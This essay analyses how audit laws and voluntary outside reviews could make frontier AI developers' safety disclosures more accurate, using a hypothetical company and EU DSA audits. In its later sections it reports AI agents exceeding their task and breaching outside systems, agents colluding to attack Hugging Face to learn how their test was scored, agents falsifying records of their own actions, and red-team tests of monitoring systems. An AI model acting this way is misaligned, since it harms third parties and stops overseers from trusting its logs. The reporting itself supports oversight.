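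Even a good list needs someone to check how the company applies it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in an adequacy report as too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the original text. Journalists and researchers could not start a review, and the procedure does not cover compliance reports.

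The auditor could do the same check sooner, because it wrote the text that the company wants to remove. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers consider the general scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons hold up, whether the company has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything redacted affects the reviewer's disagreements with the report. A legislature could require an auditor's statement on these points in every published audit report. It could also bar companies from redacting the auditor's opinion, the general nature of each material deviation, and any limits on the auditor's access. Larkfield could still redact the details of its network, but it would have to disclose that an untested model had been online.

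## How audit findings can change what companies must disclose

Suppose Larkfield publishes its audit report on time, with few redactions. Readers learn that the phrase "appropriate safeguards" describes nothing and that the filter doesn't cover business customers. But Larkfield still uses the phrase in its framework and assures the public on its website that the filter protects every user.

An audit finding can change what companies disclose in four ways:

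1. The company corrects a statement that the auditor has shown to be false.
2. The company answers the auditor's recommendations and explains what it will repair.
3. A government lawyer investigates and seeks a penalty or a court order.
4. Officials notice the same gap at several companies and require all of them to disclose more.

### Larkfield under the Illinois law

The false claim on the website is the easier problem. The enacted Illinois law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Before the audit, Larkfield could perhaps have argued that its staff believed the filter covered everyone, but that argument would be hard to make now that it has the auditor's report. The law doesn't expressly require companies to correct old statements, but Larkfield would take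 a legal risk by leaving the page up.

The phrase "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to be false, but the auditor could still call it a material deviation and recommend that Larkfield check every commitment for wording that nobody can test. Larkfield would have to publish the recommendation but would not have to respond to it. It could keep the phrase for another year without giving a reason, but if it improved the phrase, it would have to publish a justification, as it must for any material change to its framework.

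The Attorney General could sue, arguing that a framework with an empty phrase in place of its safeguards is not a "compliant document." Larkfield would reply that the law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" the topic. If the Attorney General won, Larkfield would pay at most $1 million for a first violation. The penalty clause provides only for money, so the court might not order Larkfield to rewrite anything. The state's emergency management agency has even less power. The main fine it can impose by itself is $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts or to correct false information in it.

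Suppose auditors find equally empty phrases at four other developers. The law gives the agency no express power to require better ones, but the agency can recommend changes to the law in a yearly report to the Governor and the legislature. The first of these reports is due by January 1, 2029. Some of the first audit reports may not appear until that year, so the first recommendations based on a full set of audits will probably come in January 2030. Legislators would then have to pass a bill, and companies might not have to comply until 2031, three years after the audit duty began.

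### Larkfield under the federal draft

Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, Larkfield would have 30 days after the audit's completion to tell the Commerce Department's AI center what it had done, or intended to do, about each recommendation. It would have to include the auditor's signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. Within another 14 days, it would have to give the auditor a written account of what it had actually done. The center could order an extra audit to check the company's changes.

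If Larkfield proposed to replace "appropriate safeguards" with "robust safeguards," the auditor would have to judge whether the new wording was enough, and the center would see that judgment. The auditor would also have to keep monitoring for changes to the model that made a favorable finding invalid. It would have seven days to report such a change, and Larkfield would then have seven days to respond.

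Larkfield could still respond that it planned to do nothing. The draft would penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access, or filing a false response, but not directly for rejecting a recommendation. The strength of the procedure would depend on the rules the center would have to write on the "circumstances mandating corrective action."

The draft is weaker than the Illinois law in two ways that matter here. First, it prohibits only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, so it might not cover the claim on Larkfield's website. If Larkfield repeated the claim in its next transparency report, the audit would at least make it hard for the company to say it didn't know the claim was false. Second, the draft's list of topics for a framework omits how the developer applies safeguards. This looks like a drafting mistake, because a later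 item refers to "such mitigation" as if an earlier one had covered how the developer applies it. Under the current wording, a lawyer would struggle to show that the empty phrase broke the law, even if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate.

If a company violated the rules, the U.S. Attorney General could seek daily fines and an injunction. The injunction is more useful for disclosure because a court can use it to order the company to publish what is missing.

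The biggest difference from Illinois is that the Secretary of Commerce could address gaps that several companies share by regulating the minimum quality of the required publications. The Secretary could also set the thresholds and methods that companies use to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. After seeing five frameworks with empty phrases, for example, the Secretary could require every framework to specify whom each safeguard covers and how long it withstood expert testers. Larkfield would then have to replace its phrase with those facts. The center would also publish periodic summaries of findings across companies, which would show the public how common the problem was.

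There might not be enough time for this. The Secretary's power to write these rules, and the disclosure and audit requirements, would expire three years after enactment. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, officials might not have two rounds of reports before mid-2029. That would leave the Secretary about a year to propose a rule, take public comments and issue the final version, which would then lapse unless Congress renewed the law.

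Another clause could block the rule altogether. It forbids any government to use information that companies or evaluators give the center, as part of its listed duties, to regulate the activity concerned. Those duties include reviewing audit reports, so the clause may cover the reports. A court might reject this reading, since the same draft directs the center to refer audit matters for enforcement. But a company that opposed the rule would have a strong incentive to make the argument. The sponsors could prevent this by exempting audit reports from the clause.

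### Who can change the rules

| | Recurring outside audits to learn from | Who can require more detail in every framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | State office, by rule, within the limits of its powers |
| Illinois law | Yes, from 2028 | Legislature, after a yearly agency report |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, every six months | Secretary of Commerce, for three years |
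| ARI blueprint | Yes | Federal regulator, at fixed intervals for nine years |

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the federal draft with the state laws and notes that California also has a yearly review, but of its law's definitions. Those definitions determine which companies and models the law covers, so updating them could bring a new developer under SB 53 without making any company's framework clearer.

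New York could use the findings of Illinois audits to write disclosure rules. Illinois will have no agency that can turn the findings into rules, while New York has such an agency but no audits of its own. The same companies will be subject to both laws, and New York officials will be able to read the published Illinois reports. If New York then required frameworks to name the customers that each safeguard covers, Larkfield would be unlikely to write a vaguer version for Illinois. This would work only if the published reports kept enough detail after redaction and New York's office had the power to require that much disclosure.

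Leaving changes in disclosure rules to a legislature makes elected representatives responsible for new burdens and gives companies a clear, stable text. But developers replace their tests within months, and a legislature may take years to respond to a pattern of findings. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how California manages risk for years.

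Under the blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, Congress would write the main areas of risk into law. The regulator could add areas but not remove those in the statute, and would periodically raise the minimum standard for each. When raising a standard, it would consider companies' published commitments, government technical analysis, independent research and the combined findings of examinations. One company's good practice could therefore lead to a requirement for every company, but only after the regulator had weighed it against other evidence.

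### How Europe turns findings into published answers

The European Union already has a working version of most of this procedure. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The law covers matters such as illegal content and advertising, which differ greatly from catastrophic risk, but its auditors face the same difficulty of checking companies that write much of their own risk management.

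The auditor rates the company's compliance with each obligation as "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative." *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the article of the law that requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timeframe for any rating below "positive." The company then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report," in which it either explains how it will carry out the recommendations or justifies not doing so and describes any alternative measures.

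Companies must publish both documents. Google (2025), for example, issued an implementation report for the audit year that ended in May 2025. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, also planned workshops where companies would present their risk assessments to national regulators and civil society groups, according to IEU Monitoring's *Q&A on audit reports under Digital Services Act*.

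Under these rules, Larkfield would have to either replace "appropriate safeguards" with a better phrase or defend it publicly. Anyone could compare its answer with the auditor's recommendation, and the next auditor could check whether it had done what it said. Illinois could easily add this requirement, since developers already have 30 days to publish the audit report.

### What the first two rounds found

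Auditors examined 19 platforms and search engines in the first round, published in late 2024, and 23 in the second, a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the auditors' opinions on individual obligations.

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

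In the second round, 19 of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion. The most common failure concerned the notices platforms send after deciding what to do about reported content. In 43 percent of the reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether these notices arrived on time and explained how to appeal.

KPMG found that compliance with transparency reporting rules had risen significantly, although the quality of the reports was still uneven. Auditors no longer gave negative opinions on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, but platforms still explained too little about how much weight that software gives each factor.

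These figures call for some caution, partly because KPMG audits platforms under the DSA and so has a commercial interest in showing that the audits work. Four of the services in the second round were new, which makes the comparison less exact. The percentages also exclude obligations on which an auditor gave no opinion, so the average is higher if an auditor declines to judge an obligation that the platform would otherwise have failed.

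The audits also made public how companies interpret vague legal words. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives examples from Facebook's report. Facebook interpreted the requirement to handle complaints in a "timely" way as meaning within 72 hours. It counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content if they did so seven times in a year, and blocked them for 24 hours in the region concerned. Holznagel finds that threshold surprisingly lenient, but he could not have criticized it before the audit made it public.

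An AI auditor could do the same for Larkfield by publishing what Larkfield's staff take "appropriate" to mean. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether their definition was right. If they defined it as "whatever the head of safety approves," readers would understand how little Larkfield had promised in its framework.

### How X escaped its auditor's findings

The social media platform X received the harshest report of the first round of audits. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on X's compliance with its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. For example, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. No other platform's auditor gave a negative opinion on these duties.

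In its implementation report, X refused FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. X's stated reasons were that the Commission was investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO. Only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors that year.

BDO belongs to an association of accounting firms that had advised its members to withhold their opinion, in many cases, on any duty the Commission was investigating. BDO followed that advice, so the second report contained no conclusion on the duties that FTI had found X to be breaching. X had refused to act on FTI's negative opinions, yet in KPMG's count it received nothing worse than "positive with comments" on any obligation that year. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because so many investigations were open.

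The accounting firms argue that they can't give an opinion on some provisions because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. This can leave large gaps in an audit. EY, another member of the association, gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook. Holznagel finds no legal basis for skipping provisions and points out that an audit is especially useful where a regulator already suspects a violation.

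Neither the Illinois law nor the federal draft addresses this problem. If the Illinois Attorney General began investigating Larkfield's filter, its auditor might decline to examine the filter for the same reason. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that an investigation does not excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion.

Holznagel makes two other criticisms that apply directly to vague safety frameworks. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. EY used Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them, so it could find that Meta met its definition of "timely" but not that the definition was too generous. The auditors also tested little. To check one duty, EY inspected a submission and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt. Several auditors expressly gave no opinion on the design of the platforms' algorithms.

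Albert similarly finds that, on systemic risk, auditors mostly checked that platforms had documented a process, and recommended clearer policies where they found it inadequate. The advocacy groups Liberties and EPD compared platforms' first and second risk reports on elections and public debate, and want regulators to set clearer benchmarks (*From First to Second Iteration*). Without benchmarks, an auditor who avoids interpreting the law can do little more than ask for better documentation.

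### Whether the audits led to enforcement

By January 2026, the Commission had sent companies 58 formal requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations as a result, according to KPMG. It had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X for poor transparency about advertising and misleading verification badges.

Enforcement can change what a company discloses. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, TikTok made a binding commitment to label paid content more clearly and to provide a public archive of its advertisements with more detailed information about each one. This changed what users and researchers could see, and TikTok paid no fine.

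It's hard to credit the audits with these results because the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. The Commission also reaches its own legal findings rather than relying on the auditor's. So far, the DSA is good evidence that a regulator can force companies to disclose more, but weaker evidence that an audit finding can lead to this.

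The DSA has also expanded considerably in practice without formal amendments, according to Compact, but none of the accounts cited here shows that audit findings caused the expansion. Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national regulators searched the first risk assessments and audits for risks that recurred across platforms. In 2025 the Commission also issued guidelines on protecting children, under which a platform can no longer rely only on users stating their own age. It brought voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation under the audits too.

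Regulators' guidance may affect audits more clearly than audits affect the guidance. Auditors can now compare a platform's age checks with the Commission's nonbinding guidelines, which are much more specific than the law. An Illinois agency that cannot make rules could similarly publish examples of clear and unclear safeguard descriptions, which an auditor could cite when asking Larkfield to explain its wording.

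### Penalties and company size

The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The American laws and proposals use fixed amounts, which matter less as companies grow.

| Company's annual revenue | Illinois, first violation ($1 million) | Illinois, later violation ($3 million) | Federal draft, one violation lasting 30 days ($30 million) | Fine at the DSA's 6% ceiling |
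|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 6% | $30 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.6% | $300 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.06% | $3 billion |

The federal draft's daily fines would reach the European ceiling after 30 days for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe the same share of its revenue only after violating the rules for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, and the draft would expire long before then.

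The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may nonetheless be less stringent than the states'. The draft counts each day of a continuing violation as one violation, while the state laws don't clearly prevent the authorities from counting several in a day. This could matter for a company that made many false statements at once. But if a single defective framework stayed online, after four days the federal fine would exceed Illinois's maximum for a later violation.

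Whether a fine changes Larkfield's behavior depends on the cost of complying. Suppose extending the filter to business customers would cost $5 million a year. A single $1 million fine would be cheaper, and Larkfield might reasonably doubt that the Attorney General would sue again soon. A $30 million fine would make complying the cheaper choice. Losing a few large customers who had read the audit report might do the same, which is one reason publishing the report can matter more than a small fine.

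A high maximum fine doesn't guarantee large or quick fines. The Commission took two years to fine X and had still not decided whether X had breached its duties on systemic risk. A regulator that must prove a complicated violation may prefer to negotiate a promise, as with TikTok. If a company's framework is vague, a modest daily fine until it publishes a clear version would probably work better than the distant threat of an enormous fine.

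### Whether private auditors would be writing the law

If several auditors decide that "appropriate safeguards" is unacceptable and an official turns their view into a rule, unelected private firms will have influenced the law. Formal procedures limit that influence. The Secretary of Commerce would have to propose a rule and consider public comments before adopting it, so Larkfield and its critics could both object. Under ARI's blueprint, private auditors would supply information for the next set of standards but could not make or interpret them.

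Britain's Online Safety Act divides the roles in a similar way. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the regulator, Ofcom, must obtain a report from a "skilled person" before it can issue certain orders about detecting child abuse material. Ofcom considers the report as evidence and decides whether to issue the order.

Informal influence is harder to control. The accounting firms' advice on investigations had no legal force, yet it determined what auditors left out of their reports on some of the world's largest platforms. Albert notes that by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. If the few firms that audited frontier developers agreed on a lenient meaning of "material deviation," companies would soon treat it as the rule. A regulator could prevent this by publishing its own interpretation early, but it would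 need staff who read the audits closely enough to notice the problem.

Audit firms also make money from new requirements. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes the European and British mandates as foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry. Firms in that industry will tend to see reasons for more auditing. A regulator should therefore ask for the evidence behind a recommendation, such as how testers defeated a safeguard, rather than just counting how many auditors made it.

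In Europe, auditors seem at least as likely to interpret the law too little as too much. Holznagel wants them to explain what they think each duty requires, even if they disagree, because the disagreement helps regulators and the public work out a common standard. If an auditor explained why "appropriate safeguards" must cover business customers, Larkfield could dispute that interpretation and the regulator could rule on it.

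### Whether companies would promise less

Larkfield could also respond to a bad finding by removing the promise it broke from its framework. Illinois would allow this if Larkfield published a justification and still covered the required topics. A regulator that turns good practice into binding rules could make companies even more cautious about what they promise. If Larkfield adds a new way of testing its filter to its framework, an auditor will check every year that staff use it, and officials may later require it of every company. Larkfield might prefer to use the method without disclosing it until it is sure the method works.

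The second consequence is not entirely bad for Larkfield, because its rivals would bear the same burden. Companies with strong safeguards may welcome a rule that forces others to catch up. Companies that are still experimenting, or whose safeguards are weak, are the most likely to hold back.

The two rounds of DSA audits can't show how common this would be, because the DSA imposes most of the platforms' duties directly and leaves them fewer promises to withdraw. Platforms can loosen those duties mainly by choosing lenient definitions, as Facebook seems to have done with "frequently." In Illinois, a developer writes many of its own obligations, so it can weaken or withdraw much more.

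A minimum standard would limit how far a company could weaken its commitments. Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but the new standards could never give the public a smaller margin of safety than the previous ones. Larkfield could withdraw a promise that went beyond the minimum, but not one that the minimum required.

Regulators can also require companies to disclose facts instead of making promises. For example, a rule could require Larkfield to disclose whom its filter covers and how long it withstood expert testers, but leave the company free to choose its safeguards. Larkfield could comply by admitting that the filter excluded business customers and failed within two days. Because the rule would not require any promises, it would give Larkfield no reason to weaken the ones it makes.

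Companies also need some protection when they disclose bad news. ARI would have developers report regularly on how far they have automated their own AI research, and would not penalize them for a truthful disclosure alone or for correcting an error in good faith. If the same protection applied to safety frameworks and public statements, Larkfield would have a reason to correct its website before the audit.

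## What outside reviews of AI companies have found so far

Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, so the evidence on how AI developers respond to outside findings comes from reviews they agreed to. METR, the nonprofit whose researcher found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, has done many of these. It has been wary of the word "audit" and wrote in an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything." Its recent work is much closer to auditing, but each review described here covers part of a report, one set of controls or one incident, rather than a company's whole safety framework.

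### Tests of models and reviews of companies

METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes both tests of models and reviews of companies. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Tests like these can't show whether anyone at Larkfield read the results before connecting a model to the internet, so a reviewer has to examine the company to find out.

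Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated hacking task 43 times, with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published an incident report in August, and Anthropic published its own analysis of the model's behavior in October.

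Because the safeguards were off, the test could not show whether they work. It did expose a problem with AISI's standard practice of deliberately leaving internet access on during these tests, which AISI has since ended. Outside testers can cause harm, so a law that gives auditors access to powerful models should also require them to contain their tests.

In October 2025, METR did a review that fell between the two kinds. It assessed the methods OpenAI had used to test gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's follow-up. That follow-up was a small, voluntary version of the published answers that the EU requires from large platforms.

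The table lists METR's main reviews of companies, as opposed to models.

| Published | Subject | What the reviewers saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other materials | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other materials | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
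| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | Some of the monitoring and security systems, for three weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's case that risk from automated research was very low | Report and some non-public evidence | Agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |
| August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 records of agents' work, during six days on site | A detailed account of how the agents cooperated |
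| October 2026 | Anthropic's case on misaligned models | Internal report only | Published without redactions |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents | The monitoring system, for three weeks | A number of new vulnerabilities |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's updated case on automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought models might have crossed a warning threshold |

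The two tests of monitoring come closest to an adequacy audit of a company's controls, because the reviewers tried to defeat the controls instead of reading about them. One METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring, and two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tested OpenAI's. The reviewers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, which suggests that even a short visit by one or two specialists can be worthwhile.

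### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR (2025) first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. The report covered "sabotage," the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

The second review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR (2026) again agreed with the overall rating, but doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior were sensitive enough. The model might have recognized that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet, so the risk is easier to assess after release.

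Both sides also lacked relevant evidence in March. That January, an early version of the same model had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not find out until August. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and reported three, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that staff later found while gathering material to share with METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

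Preparing the evidence for METR was enough to reveal that the company's own search was incomplete. An auditor who asks for a full list of decisions or tests could have the same effect, even before choosing a sample.

METR (2026) gave its harshest assessment in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no."

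METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Someone who read only that METR "agreed" would misjudge the report's quality.

Anthropic revised both of these reports while METR was reviewing them. METR published separate reviews of each report's original and revised versions, and recommended that readers start with the original. It expected the public versions to change in line with the revisions. Auditors could also publish reviews of both versions, because this lets a company correct its mistakes without hiding them.

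The report reviewed in May relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR did not consider whether leaving them out was appropriate. A check limited to redactions won't catch evidence that a company keeps from the public by never putting it in the report.

### More access and more redactions

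METR's access and freedom to publish both changed during the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

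They had started work before Anthropic announced better terms. On October 15, the company said it had begun giving six METR staff the kind of inside access Amodei had promised in September, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Weeks after the six-person arrangement began, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A disagreement about a threshold can matter more than one about the overall risk, because thresholds determine when a company must do more under its framework.

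Readers can't easily judge who was right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern.

The lightweight review was published without redactions, while the one with far more access had most of its best evidence redacted. The more confidential information a reviewer sees, the more the company will want to remove, so deeper access can improve the reviewer's judgment much more than the public's ability to check it. METR partly made up for this by negotiating the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, a right that Illinois does not give auditors. METR also published a table of the important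 evidence that it could and could not discuss.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside inquiry so far was into the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It covered that one incident, not OpenAI's safety framework, but the investigators faced many of the problems an auditor would.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of an outside review at OpenAI. Two of the three reviewers work for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They took no payment. OpenAI set the period and the seven questions they would examine, and could redact any non-public information except the general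 scope and terms of the work. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them 1,196. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and estimated from the results that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Without the return visits, the inquiry would have ended after the planned two days and relied on the first, much smaller set.

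The outside reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as earlier accounts had said. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had created false records of their own actions. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but they are a warning to anyone who plans to audit an AI company by reading its logs. Compliance auditors normally worry that staff might alter the records, and may now have to consider whether the models altered them.

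The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents to analyze them. OpenAI supplied the model use for free, worth about $400,000. Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit at the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels to cost about the same. METR could have paid for the model use itself, since by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it also needed changes that it could not have bought. OpenAI raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute and turned off filters that had been blocking the work. An auditor may depend on a developer for such changes even if someone else pays for the audit.

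The analysis model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators were frank about the problems this caused:

- The analysis agents made mistakes that took time to notice, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart.
- They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case described plainly deceptive behavior without making clear that it was deceptive.
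- They might have lied to protect other copies of the model. The team saw no sign of this but was not confident that it would have noticed.

Without AI, the team could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. In future inquiries, investigators could have an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis, though a developer might not want a rival's model to read its transcripts. Investigators could also read a random sample of the transcripts themselves. Wijk and colleagues checked some of the work by hand, but found the material hard to follow without a lot of context.

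OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring since the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it now looks much more closely at the agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But METR's team did not see that report before publication, and its scope did not include checking the fixes. The inquiry therefore can't confirm that the new monitoring works or that OpenAI adopted it because of anything the team found.

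The investigators also admitted that, because the arrangement was voluntary, they worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission is unusually direct evidence that reviewers face this pressure even when the company isn't paying them. A legal right of access would remove much of it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigations of incidents above a set severity.

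### A lapse outside the reviewers' scope

According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for a large group of contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. This closely resembles the invented problem at Larkfield, where a filter doesn't cover business customers.

During those eleven months, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports and tested the company's monitoring of AI agents. None of this work concerned biological weapons, so METR can hardly be blamed for missing the lapse. Its two later reviews of the August report also covered other subjects, namely misalignment and automated research.

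A yearly compliance audit would have been more likely to catch the problem, though it might still have taken most of a year, because the auditor would have reviewed each of the company's commitments and asked who each safeguard covered. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapse itself, but a company that finds its own mistake also decides how to describe it.

### The compliance reviews that companies promised

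Anthropic has also promised something closer to the Illinois audit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to the yearly outside review of procedural compliance that Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025. The framework's public change log, last updated in May 2026, contains no results from such a review. Anthropic may have commissioned one and kept it private, since the commitment doesn't mention publication.

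The same log does contain the results of a self-review. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its framework in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design tests in one area around a required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

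A compliance auditor would report findings like these, and most companies have published nothing as candid. But Anthropic itself found the lapses, decided they were minor and then rewrote the rules. For example, it extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. An outside reviewer might have agreed, but without one, readers have only the company's word that the missing techniques made little difference.

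### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges thinks the arrangement could do more harm than good by looking like oversight. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants.

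METR and Anthropic have policies that partly address concerns about reviewers' independence. METR relies on donations, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and takes no payment from companies for assessments. Anthropic's framework bars reviewers, and anyone above them in their organization, from having a financial interest in the company and from being related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Under the framework, a reviewer's success also should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. These rules are stricter about personal ties than the Illinois law, which covers only financial ones. METR has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including the miscounted survey and the doubt about the warning threshold.

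The objection that outside reviewers lack authority is much stronger. Anthropic's promises are voluntary and would not stop it from ending METR's access after a bad review. METR could embarrass the company by saying publicly that it had lost access, but it could not force Anthropic to restore it. An auditor under the federal drafts could at least ask the government to penalize a company for refusing access.

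Reviewers with this much access also become targets for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. As more organizations hold developers' secrets, a regulator will need to check auditors' security as well as their independence.

### Companies that refuse

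The reviews so far show that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer, read unredacted reports, find real mistakes and publish within weeks or months. This is good evidence against the claim that such access is impractical. The reviews provide much less evidence about the companies that most need checking, because a company that expects a bad result can decline to be reviewed.

According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in its pilot risk assessments. SpaceX and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord on hiring auditors, are not on that list, though they may have used other reviewers. The detailed public reviews are mostly about Anthropic, which is the subject of six of the eight in the table. Readers can't infer from these reviews how OpenAI documents its release decisions, let alone how a developer that has never let a reviewer in does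 so.

A voluntary review is also limited to what the company is willing to show. OpenAI left its own security breach and its repairs out of the Hugging Face inquiry. Anthropic chose which sections of its risk report METR would read. These choices may have been sensible, but an audit required by law would cover a company's commitments on biological weapons whether or not the company wanted to discuss them.

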